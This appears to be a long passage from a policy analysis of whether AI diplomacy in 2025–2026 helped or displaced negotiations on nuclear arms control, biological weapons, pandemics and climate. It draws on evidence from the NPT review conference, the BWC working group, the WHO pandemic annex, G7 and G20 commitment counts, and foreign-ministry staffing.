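It seems odd that the United States promised human control and then voted against it. American diplomats said they opposed the broader resolution because it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and Klare regards their vote on nuclear command as consistent with this outlook. The United States evidently objected more to UN supervision than to human control itself.

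A government also keeps more freedom when it writes its own promise, because it can decide what "control" means and change its policy later without asking anyone. Countries without nuclear weapons help write UN texts and can ask each year what the nuclear powers have done about them. The 2025 resolution called for immediate steps, which implies that existing safeguards might be inadequate. A military that considers its safeguards sufficient might refuse to endorse that suggestion.

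Russia may also be using the word "unnecessary" to avoid the subject of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say that officers in a bunker would still have to act before any missiles flew. Moscow might not want to discuss in public how much of such a system is automatic, because uncertainty about it helps to deter an attack.

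Sethi and Samudra suspect that the nuclear powers are holding back a commitment to human control as a "bargaining chip for future negotiations". But Britain and France made that commitment in 2022 and China made part of it in 2024, so they have little left to offer. Russia could still offer it, and the United States might be able to as well, because the Trump administration hasn't said clearly whether it accepts what Biden promised. Holding it back is only useful, though, if another state will give something in return. The non-nuclear states want the commitment most, and they have little that Russia needs.

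Refusing the UN wording could also make other countries more suspicious of Russia. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that Russia is trustworthy. If a trustworthy Russia would refuse half the time, out of dislike for the wording's sponsors, and an untrustworthy one would refuse 70% of the time, a refusal lowers the rival's estimate to about 32%. The drop is modest because there are innocent reasons to refuse. Refusing a private request from Washington or Beijing for the same promise would be harder to excuse.

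### Whether AI replaces disarmament

Many countries without nuclear weapons fear that the nuclear powers will talk about making their arsenals safer instead of getting rid of them. In the 2024 summary, many parties insisted that measures to reduce risk were "not a substitute for disarmament". At the 2026 conference, the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) objected to the change from "nuclear risk reduction" to "strategic risk reduction". According to Sethi and Samudra, the coalition worried that the new wording would let nuclear powers set more conditions for disarming.

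These complaints concern risk reduction in general, but they apply easily to AI. Without giving up any nuclear weapons, a government can promise that humans will control them. The promise can make the weapons look more acceptable, as if the main danger were a faulty computer rather than a human order to launch. Reaching Critical Will notes that, in the general debate, Nepal criticised the notion of "responsible possession".

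In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge gives some support to the charge that AI commitments draw attention away from disarmament. The three countries made it in a paper on responsible nuclear practices, at a treaty review conference where many other countries were asking them to disarm. They chose a commitment that required no cuts to their arsenals and would be hard to verify. It was useful if it made accidental war less likely, but it was much less than the treaty's other parties wanted.

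By 2026 the two sides had nearly changed places. Non-nuclear countries were asking for human control, and Russia, a nuclear power, was refusing it. Human control disappeared from the text, along with no first use and a successor to New START. If AI had been an easy alternative to disarmament, Russia should have welcomed the sentence on human control and the others should have insisted on keeping it. Mexico, a member of the New Agenda Coalition, had pressed for both disarmament and human control, so it evidently did not think that one had to replace the other.

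Disarmament also remained part of the debate. Reaching Critical Will lists more than 50 countries and five groups that complained about the lack of progress on it in the first three days. The nuclear powers were resisting such complaints long before AI became a concern. The 2024 chair's summary has many pages on disarmament and one sentence on AI, which suggests that AI was not displacing it.

The final draft's milder wording is more open to suspicion because it would have let the nuclear powers discuss the "risks and benefits" of technology without promising anything. They had also removed many firmer commitments from the text. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. That would probably have been true even if the parties had adopted the draft.

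Schiff and Ashtakala had hoped for more, arguing before the conference that emerging technologies could help the parties move past stale debates. They proposed that the three Western nuclear powers join the Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly Western non-nuclear states, to promote a technical dialogue on AI in inspections and a centre to train nuclear plant operators in developing countries. This would offer poorer countries a practical benefit, unlike a promise about nuclear command.

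Such projects could be worthwhile, but they would not have settled the 2026 dispute. Software can help inspectors notice something suspicious in their data, but it can't make Iran admit them to a site or make the United States accept criticism for bombing one. Schiff and Ashtakala acknowledged that new technology might not resolve the treaty's political divisions.

The most promising opening for discussing AI may have been a part of the draft that didn't mention it. The five nuclear powers would have had to answer questions in person about their national reports, in one session each, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. A country such as Switzerland could have asked each power, in front of the other four, what role AI plays in its warning systems and which actions still require a human, though the answers might have been evasive.

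On the last day, the United States tried to save these sessions and some other proposals, but Russia and China refused to separate them from the rest. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031.

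## AI in pandemic, biological-weapons and climate negotiations

AI became another source of disagreement among governments at the NPT review. It may be more helpful in negotiations on biological weapons, pandemics and climate, because it can help people detect outbreaks, design vaccines and forecast floods. Interest in AI might also bring these older talks new participants, money, text or a president's attention. The Biological Weapons Convention has gained the most so far, but its gains have been small.

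### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, and proposed using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the specialist blog The Trench, notes that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The passage still surprised specialists, because Washington had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since.

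Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is unusually hard to verify. Inspectors at a nuclear or chemical plant can compare the amounts of material going in and coming out, but this doesn't work for living organisms, which multiply and die (Guthrie 2025). In 1993, government experts identified 21 measures that might help verify compliance. Negotiators then worked for years on a legally binding protocol but failed to agree on one in 2001.

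The White House published no plan to go with Trump's speech. The Trench reports a rumour in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If so, the proposal probably owed more to suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory than to AI diplomacy. The United States and China held no official AI talks that year.

Other governments said little. American officials briefed several of them in December, and one attendee thought the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance. In a policy paper published in late November, China restated its established position in favor of a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the Convention's members to worry less about the details and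 use the political opening.

On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. An observer writing in The Trench could recall only three earlier visits by American officials of that rank or higher in 29 years of attending the Convention's meetings, so the proposal did bring some political interest. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their reports, notice worrying research, detect outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again in the last paragraph of his remarks but did not connect it to AI.

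### What AI could verify

An AI system might compare what governments report about their laboratories with scientific papers, equipment sales and satellite images, and flag any discrepancies. Suppose it screened 10,000 laboratories, ten of which were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and flagged 90% of the offenders and 1% of the others. It would flag nine offenders and about 100 innocent laboratories, so only about one in 12 flagged laboratories would be breaking the Convention.

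Inspectors would then have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which were offenders. Visits were among the most disputed parts of the protocol that failed in 2001, and AI doesn't make them easier to accept. It could make them more useful, since inspectors with time for 109 visits would find nine offenders by going to the flagged laboratories, compared with an average of 0.1 if they chose at random.

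Governments would also have to trust the software. Guthrie asks whether a shared system might leak classified information used to train it, and whether anyone would accept its conclusions without seeing how it reached them. Russia has long accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Its deputy foreign minister complained again in September 2026 that the United States and Ukraine had not answered, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. The UN said in 2022 that it had no information about such a violation. If Russia doesn't accept the UN's statement, it would probably not accept an accusation made by an American AI system.

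AI could do more good in the less ambitious role of helping states file reports. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. By early December 2025, 117 of the roughly 190 members had done so, a record for the sixth year in a row. Bhutan's delegate said that the main obstacle for small states was a lack of resources, not of political will. Software that helped officials find the information and fill in the forms might therefore increase the number of reports without requiring states to agree on inspections.

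### Whether AI reopened the verification debate

Governments had returned to verification before Trump spoke. In 2022, the Convention's review conference set up a working group to study seven ways to strengthen the treaty, including compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft in August 2025 whose longest section was on verification. The draft proposed another group, open to all members, to examine specific measures, "including possible legally-binding measures".

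| Session | Verification in the working group | American position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Draft proposes a future group on verification | Trump had not yet made his proposal |
| December 2025 | Members fail to finish the report | A briefing and a side event, but no working paper on AI |
| February 2026 | Members agree that the future group should exist | It should examine only Articles I and II |
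| August 2026 | Members settle most of what it will discuss | Questions about "legally-binding" |
| 7–11 December 2026 | Last scheduled session | – |

Trump's speech therefore didn't reopen the debate. It might have helped the existing negotiation if American diplomats had used it to support stronger text, but they mostly tried to narrow the current text. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), another of Guthrie's reports, describes the American proposal to limit verification to the articles that ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them. Many delegations resisted, and some wanted verification to cover every part of the treaty, including its promise of peaceful cooperation.

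China and Russia say they want more than the United States does. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called in September 2026 for a universal, legally binding protocol with effective verification, according to Novosti's *Vojno-biološke aktivnosti niza zemalja pokreću ozbiljna pitanja*. Yet in December 2025 Russia had blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day. All three governments now support verification in principle but have not agreed on how to do it.

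There is little sign that AI diverted the negotiation either. The American event took up one lunch break, as did another on industry and AI in February 2026 (UN's *BWC Industry and AI*). Delegations spent far more time on older disputes, such as whether importing countries can challenge refusals to export biological equipment or exporting countries can decide for themselves. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of recent talks. Some small delegations couldn't follow all the parallel groups the chair set up in the August session, but those groups were working on the Convention itself, not on AI.

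A less visible diversion is possible if a government proposes using AI for verification, because it can then support verification in public while putting off a decision on inspections. Nobody can object to a system that doesn't exist yet. The United States may be doing this. But American governments avoided a binding protocol for more than two decades without mentioning AI, so the proposal probably made an old policy easier to present without changing it.

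AI has brought the Convention some new interest from outside government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held an event on AI and the life sciences at the August 2025 session, a month before Trump's speech (NTI). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI. Meyer opened the August 2026 session by warning that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature, and said that closing the gap between such abilities and their governance was "precisely why our work here matters".

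His warning did not speed up the work. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm some paragraphs they had already accepted informally, and Meyer ended the meeting early, saying everyone should go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The session made progress later in the week, and by the end members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The most useful part for AI may be a planned science advisory body, since its experts could study AI-designed viruses without waiting for the next review conference. Members could still lose all the agreed text, because nothing is final until they accept the whole report.

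AI doesn't seem to have attracted funding. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. The United States objected to a clause that would have let donors other than member states contribute to a fund for cooperation. Those donors might have included foundations or technology companies as well as the EU.

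The August session also offers a small test of whether goodwill from the US–China AI talks is spreading to biology. Chinese and American scientists had helped write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible research, and the United States had wanted the Convention's members to endorse them in 2022. In August 2026, three months after Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks, the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines. China had already accepted a change from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and refused to go further. Agreement on this sentence should have been easy if goodwill were spreading.

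### The Pandemic Agreement and its annex

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, but countries can't begin to ratify it until they finish the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

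Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains the disagreement over access to the data. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have quick, easy access. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in an open database, which helped others design vaccines within months. Poorer countries remember that rich ones then bought most of the early doses. Some of them want a closed database whose users would have to register and sign contracts with the WHO, so that a company couldn't take the data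 and owe nothing.

Negotiators working on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what laboratories and databases would have to do, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an organisation that campaigns for developing countries. A ninth round ended without agreement on 13 November, but the French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, called it remarkably constructive, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target.

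AI could change this bargain. Researchers recently trained a model on millions of natural genomes and used it to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria (Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*). If companies can design more of their vaccines from data alone, a country that publishes a genome gives up more of its bargaining power, which strengthens the case for registering users of the data. The same data could also help someone design a weapon, so biosecurity experts might side with poorer countries in supporting registration. Drug companies could reply that if AI speeds up vaccine design, open data would be even more valuable in an emergency.

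No AI summit or round of US–China AI talks has produced an agreed pandemic measure. AI safety institutes have come closer. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an AI model before its release, including its knowledge of biology. Such tests could prevent a man-made outbreak, and they bring biologists from the two governments together. But these governments were already close allies, and the tests don't help countries report outbreaks or share vaccines.

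The clearest practical benefit came from domestic AI policy. In October 2023, Biden's executive order on AI required officials to develop rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus. The Trump administration later replaced these rules. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the journal *Science* reported that biosecurity experts gave the new version "tempered praise". Concern about AI thus led to work on biological risk, but through a presidential order rather than a negotiation. An agreement among the main DNA-producing countries would be more effective, because a buyer turned away by an American company could otherwise try one abroad.

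The United States can no longer pursue such an agreement as a member of the WHO. Its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States had also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. Trump's later AI talks with Xi gave him no evident reason to reconsider.

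There is no clear sign that AI diplomacy crowded out work on the annex. Governments held nine rounds of talks in about 16 months, and the UN General Assembly held a meeting on pandemics in September 2026, the same month as the US–China summit. Governments met often but still disagreed about who should get the vaccines.

### AI at the climate conferences

At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, AI appeared mainly in voluntary projects. Brazil and its partners launched an AI Climate Institute to teach people in developing countries to use AI on climate problems, and a Green Digital Action Hub to help countries reduce the technology industry's environmental damage. These projects may be useful, but they didn't commit any country to cut its emissions. Some of this work began before climate was discussed much at the recent AI summits; the UN climate convention's technology bodies started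 an initiative on AI in 2023.

Disputes over fossil fuels and finance defeated the main agreement at the 2026 conference in Antalya, and a training programme or a better flood forecast could not have settled them. There is also no sign that delegates failed because they were busy with AI.

AI meetings have produced little for climate in return. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France and two UN agencies launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, with 11 countries and 37 technology companies among its first members. The coalition promotes ways to measure and reduce AI's energy use, but it set no limits on emissions. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's main declaration.

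AI affects the climate because data centres need a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. But the remedy is mostly the same as for factories or homes, which is to use power efficiently and produce it without burning fossil fuels. Negotiators don't need AI experts to identify it. AI competition may also make agreement harder, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to keep old coal plants running. Trump has cited AI's demand for electricity in support of coal.

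American withdrawal from international climate bodies and agreements closes the most obvious route from AI talks to a climate agreement. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered it to leave the 1992 climate convention, which requires a year's notice, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who now leads the AI talks with China, also announced that the country was leaving the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. Obama could take what he agreed with Xi on climate to a UN conference, but the current administration sent no official delegation to the last one.

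### Where AI changes the risk

Cooperation is most likely to carry over between AI talks and talks on another risk where AI changes that risk, because governments then need people who understand both subjects. The carry-over is weakest where the two sets of talks share only ministers, companies or a conference centre.

| Risk | How AI changes it | What the talks gained | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
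| Biological weapons | May help people make weapons, and help others detect them | A presidential proposal and expert events | Consensus, export controls and the legal status of verification |
| Pandemics | Makes genetic data more valuable and more dangerous | No agreed text | Who gets vaccines, and on what terms |
| Climate | Raises demand for electricity | Voluntary projects | Fossil fuels and finance |

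Biology fits the rule best. The American research institute RAND (2026) argues that AI is making biological attacks, which have been beyond most people's ability, easier to carry out. It proposes nine safeguards, including controlled access to sensitive AI tools, checks on customers who buy biological materials, and early warning of outbreaks. Several of these lose their effect if the United States acts alone, so it would have a reason to seek an agreement even with governments it distrusts.

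The size of the danger is uncertain. In a 2025 study, novices had access to AI models in a real laboratory, and an analysis by SecureBio and RAND found that the models often gave them wrong advice. This finding is only limited reassurance, because newer models are more capable. Governments could therefore reasonably disagree about how urgent the problem is.

A shared danger also doesn't guarantee that governments will pay for protection. The *Washington Post* reported in 2026 that Trump's biodefence team had shrunk and that its new safeguards were late, even as concern about AI-designed pathogens grew.

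US membership is a rival explanation for the rule. The United States still belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has left the WHO and is leaving the climate convention. The Biological Weapons Convention may have gained more from AI just because the United States still attends its meetings. Pandemics are the best test, because AI changes the risk but the United States is absent. The WHO talks have gained no agreed text from AI, which suggests that membership matters as well, though one case can't prove it. If American and Chinese officials ever turn their concern about AI and biology into an agreement, they will probably have to start in their own dialogue or at the Biological Weapons Convention, to which both countries still belong.

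## Summit agendas and foreign-ministry staff

AI did little to help or hinder the talks on biological weapons, pandemics and climate once they had begun. But it could still crowd out work on these risks earlier, when leaders set summit agendas or foreign ministries decide which officials to hire. Summit documents and staff numbers provide some evidence of whether this happens.

### Counting promises at the G7

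The leaders of seven rich democracies and the European Union meet every year at the G7 summit. Researchers at the University of Toronto read the documents from each summit and count the commitments, which are specific promises of future action that the leaders make together. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026) lists the totals since 1975. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) counts the commitments on AI up to 2025, and *G7 performance on climate change* (G7 France: The Évian Summit 2026) covers those on climate. The rounded climate figures below are calculated from its percentages.

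| Summit | All commitments | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Biarritz | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020, online | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–2023, three summits | 1,672 | 7 | About 166 |
| 2024, Apulia | 469 | 25 | About 14 |
| 2025, Kananaskis | 150 | 48 | 21 |
| 2026, Evian | 172 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are rough because they give a promise to "explore" something the same weight as a promise to pay for it. The researchers' own lists also give different totals for 2023, 698 commitments in one and 653 in another.

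AI's share of commitments rose from 5% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, mainly because the total fell by two thirds. Commitments on AI rose by 23, while those on everything else fell by 342. Even if every new AI commitment had replaced one on another subject, crowding out would explain only about 7% of that fall. The main reason was that Canada, the host, issued a few short statements on chosen subjects instead of one long communiqué, and Donald Trump agreed to all of them.

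Shares of text can mislead in the same way. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott (2026) reports that the share of the leaders' words about these subjects and quantum computing rose from 13% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, even though the number of words about them fell from 3,927 to 2,157.

Other subjects lost ground at Kananaskis too. *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026) notes that leaders paid much less attention to health and nuclear non-proliferation, as well as to trade, education and the economy. Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, found no action on health and no use of the term "climate change" in the seven main documents. The 21 climate commitments were mostly about wildfires.

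In 2018, when G7 leaders first made commitments on AI, 21 of the 24 dealt with its risks. In 2025 only a minority did (eight), and the rest mainly encouraged companies and governments to use AI. If AI took space from other catastrophic risks that year, most of that space went to economic policy rather than to diplomacy about AI risk.

The change from 2023 to 2024 fits crowding out better. Climate commitments fell from about 55 a year to about 14, while AI commitments rose from six to 25. Joe Biden was president in both years, so a change of US administration doesn't explain the shift. But the 19 extra AI commitments could account for less than half of the drop in climate commitments, and Italy, the 2024 host, had its own priorities, including Africa and migration.

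The year before, attention to AI had risen alongside attention to the older risks. At Hiroshima in 2023, the leaders started a joint process on AI rules, issued a separate statement on nuclear disarmament, and gave climate 35% of their text, the highest share so far. They had room for all three because their documents ran to 30,000 words. Long documents require little work from leaders because officials write them, so Hiroshima shows only that AI need not displace other subjects on paper.

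### Why climate disappeared from Evian

The 2026 summit at Evian, in France, helps to distinguish three easily confused reasons why issues other than AI get less time: AI takes up the time, governments drop those issues for reasons of their own, or wars take time from every issue, including AI.

| Possible cause | What changed | What happened to other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI commitments fell from 48 in 2025 to none in 2026 | Climate fell from 21 to none; health rose to 29 |
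| Governments' own priorities | Biden replaced Trump in 2021 | Climate rose from none to about 55 a year |
| War | The United States attacked Iran in February 2026 | Leaders did less on economic imbalances |

Climate vanished from the agenda at Evian, just when it should have recovered if AI had been keeping it off. It had also been missing in 2019 and 2020, when the leaders made only one commitment on AI across both years. Trump was president in both periods. Focus 2030's *G7 2027* (2026) reports that climate change and gender equality disappeared from the Evian texts under American influence, and AI is unlikely to explain the loss of gender equality.

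The war seems to have mattered mostly for economic policy. Kirton thinks it led the leaders to do less about global economic imbalances, the first priority of the host, Emmanuel Macron. He also thinks the peace deal Trump announced just before the summit gave them more room to address Ukraine. The war may have set back work on climate as well, because it made governments worry about oil supplies. War can also bring a catastrophic risk onto the agenda, since four of the commitments concerned Iran.

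The health figures are weak support for the opposite claim, that AI's disappearance made room for health. Of the 29 health commitments, 18 were about cancer, a subject that Macron had chosen. The other 11 were about Ebola, which was not on the agenda until the WHO declared an emergency on 17 May, a month before the summit. An outbreak evidently gets leaders' attention whatever else they had planned to discuss. In 2020, during the first months of Covid-19, health took 44% of all commitments, compared with an average of 12% for 2016–2025, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7 performance on health* (2026).

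Commitments are also a poor measure of how leaders spend their time. At Evian, G7 leaders gave their final session to AI and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that they had held a formal session with business representatives only once before, with internet companies in 2011. The long discussion led to no general commitments, partly because the United States had restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models days earlier and was still working out its position on regulation.

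Counting by subject also understates how much of Evian went to AI, which the table puts at zero. Ten commitments on children's safety online count as digital policy, and *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes other passages on evaluating AI models and sharing information on cyber threats. AI may have taken an hour or two that leaders could have spent on pandemics or nuclear weapons, but they still agreed on an Ebola statement, and more time would not have persuaded Trump to accept one on climate.

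Commitments on nuclear weapons are harder to count because G7 leaders mostly mention these weapons in passages about particular countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Senior officials called non-proliferation directors do much of the work. G7 Research Group's *G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Meetings* lists statements from the directors in 2022, 2023, 2024 and April 2026, when they wrote about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty just before its review conference. It lists none for 2025, the year with the most AI commitments. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because 2025 was also Trump's first year back in office and the directors don't work on AI policy.

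### The G20 and BRICS

The G20 includes China, India, Russia and other large economies as well as the G7 countries. Its recent commitments appear in *The 2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2023), *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2024) and *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025).

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
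| Digital economy, including AI | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Health | 25 | 11 | 9 |
| Climate | 19 | 28 | 10 |
| All subjects | 242 | 174 | 195 |

The number of health commitments fell by 16 in two years, and those on digital subjects fell by two, so digital subjects can't have displaced health. Five of the 195 commitments in 2025 were about AI. The fall in climate commitments is partly due to how the category is defined, since the eight commitments leaders made on disasters that year are counted separately. Nuclear weapons are not a separate category.

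The hosts' interests explain these numbers better. South Africa emphasised development in 2025, and the United States stayed away. The United States then took over as host for 2026, made technology one of its three priorities along with energy and the economy, and planned few ministerial meetings. T20 South Africa's *G20*, from a network of research institutes attached to the G20, says Washington had already decided to exclude the climate and environment working group's subjects.

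The Miami summit in December could therefore have AI on its short agenda and leave out climate. That would be misleading evidence of crowding out, though it might look like the clearest case so far, because Trump opposes climate commitments even when the agenda has room for them. Dropping a subject he doesn't strongly object to would be better evidence. Health may stay on even his shorter agenda, since he agreed at Evian that the United States would call a meeting of G20 foreign ministers on Ebola.

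Many G20 members wanted a narrower agenda anyway. In a review of its work, the G20 (2025) recorded broad agreement that it should concentrate on economic growth, and found that it had achieved less on newer subjects such as culture, tourism and disasters. But members listed health, energy, climate and the digital economy among the subjects to keep, so they evidently did not see AI as a replacement for work on health, energy or climate.

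BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a useful comparison because the United States is not a member. Its 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro adopted 126 commitments (D'Auria, *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*). The leaders issued separate statements on AI governance and climate finance, and launched a partnership against diseases linked to poverty and inequality. Their declaration lists all three in a single paragraph (BRICS, 2025). When no member insisted on removing climate, AI and climate could each have their own document. One summit can't establish a trend, and none of the three initiatives required the leaders to give up anything important.

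### Diplomats and technology envoys

AI competes with other catastrophic risks more for foreign-ministry staff time than for space in summit communiqués. An official who spends a month on AI can't spend that month on nuclear weapons, but negotiators can always add another paragraph to a communiqué.

Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and Kenya named a special envoy on technology in 2023. Such an appointment makes little difference to arms control in a large foreign ministry, but it may occupy one of the few senior people a small ministry has for any global issue.

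American diplomacy lost many specialists in 2025. On 11 July, the State Department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers as part of a reorganisation. The department also closed its climate office and merged its bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation. Mallory Stewart had led one of them when she met Chinese officials in 2023. One assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw, is now responsible for both subjects. He led the American delegation at the 2026 NPT conference only briefly, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

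The department also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include AI and cyber attacks, at about the time arms control lost an office. This fits the crowding-out view, but the administration would probably have made most of the cuts even if nobody had proposed an AI bureau. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the reorganisation as a way to shrink the department and end duplication, and he also cut offices for refugees and human rights. The administration had rejected climate diplomacy and left the WHO for reasons unrelated to AI.

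The number of arms control officials who moved to the new bureau would be better evidence than its name. But public accounts of the reorganisation mostly give totals for the whole department, so they don't show whether the bureau's staff came from arms control or cyber policy.

The United Nations has been shrinking as well. At the end of December 2025, the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and abolished around 2,900 posts. The WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Late and missing contributions, above all from the United States, caused most of these cuts.

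The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI four months before it approved the smaller budget. New bodies need staff to prepare their meetings, which makes them harder to justify when existing bodies are losing staff. But the panel consists of 40 outside experts and the Dialogue is a yearly conference, so cancelling both would have restored at most a small fraction of the lost posts.

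### The burden on small missions

A large country's mission in Geneva has separate diplomats for disarmament, health and technology. A small state may have three or four diplomats there to cover everything, including trade, migration and human rights. Some small states can't afford their own offices, and the Commonwealth runs shared ones for its small members in Geneva and New York.

Some small delegations already struggle to keep up with the Biological Weapons Convention alone. Adding AI to their diplomats' duties could seriously hurt that work, even if the United States and China could take on AI without the same problem.

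The calendar for February to July 2026 shows where the conflicts arose.

| Date | Meeting | Who usually attends |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 February | Military AI (REAIM), A Coruña | Disarmament and defence officials |
| Early February | WHO executive board, Geneva | Health officials and health attachés |
| February | Biological Weapons Convention working group, Geneva | Disarmament diplomats and scientists |
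| 16–20 February | AI summit, New Delhi | Leaders and technology ministers |
| Late April to 22 May | NPT Review Conference, New York | Disarmament diplomats, many of them from Geneva |
| From 18 May | World Health Assembly, Geneva | Health ministers and health attachés |
| July | Global Dialogue on AI, Geneva | Technology ministers and diplomats from many fields |

AI competed most directly with the other risks for diplomats' time in February. The A Coruña meeting took place in the same week as the WHO's executive board. Large countries could send different people to each, but a Geneva diplomat who covered both health and disarmament had to choose, and also had to prepare for the Biological Weapons Convention that month. The New Delhi summit was less of a problem because most governments sent people from their capitals.

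The worst scheduling conflict came in May and did not involve AI. The World Health Assembly opened in Geneva on Monday 18 May, just as the NPT conference began its last week in New York. The Ebola emergency was a day old, and the pandemic annex was still unfinished. Many Geneva disarmament diplomats travel to New York for the NPT conference. A small mission with only one disarmament diplomat could send that person to New York and have less help at the Assembly, or keep them in Geneva and have less influence on the nuclear text.

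The UN held no meeting on AI that week. Trump and Xi Jinping's talks on AI had ended in Beijing on 15 May and did not require anyone from a small mission. If AI contributed to the May conflict, it did so earlier, by taking up time that diplomats could have spent preparing.

AI meetings probably took up a modest amount of diplomats' time. In 2026, a diplomat who covers disarmament has four weeks of the NPT conference, a week in New York from 30 November for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and a week in Geneva from 7 December for the Biological Weapons Convention. That is 30 working days, not counting the convention's earlier sessions or the General Assembly. The A Coruña summit took two days. Even if the diplomat also spent a full week on the Global Dialogue, AI would have added seven working days, or less than a quarter of that total. But for diplomats already short of time, seven days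 could be all they have to prepare for one of the other meetings.

More countries sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva than to the NPT conference in New York, even though fewer countries have missions in Geneva. Governments may be more interested in AI than in another dispute about disarmament. But a short meeting is also easier to attend than four weeks of negotiations, and many of the ministers who went to the Dialogue would never have gone to a nuclear conference.

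Participant lists could settle part of this. If diplomats who attended A Coruña or the Dialogue then missed biological weapons meetings they used to attend, AI diplomacy would be a likely cause. It would not be a likely cause if their countries had stopped attending years earlier or had cut the post. Large missions would be a useful comparison, because crowding out should affect them much less.

The NPT conference's failure is still hard to blame on a shortage of diplomats. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, lists "inattention" among the treaty's troubles, along with intransigence and ineptitude, but he mainly blames the positions of the United States and the other nuclear powers, which had plenty of staff at the conference.

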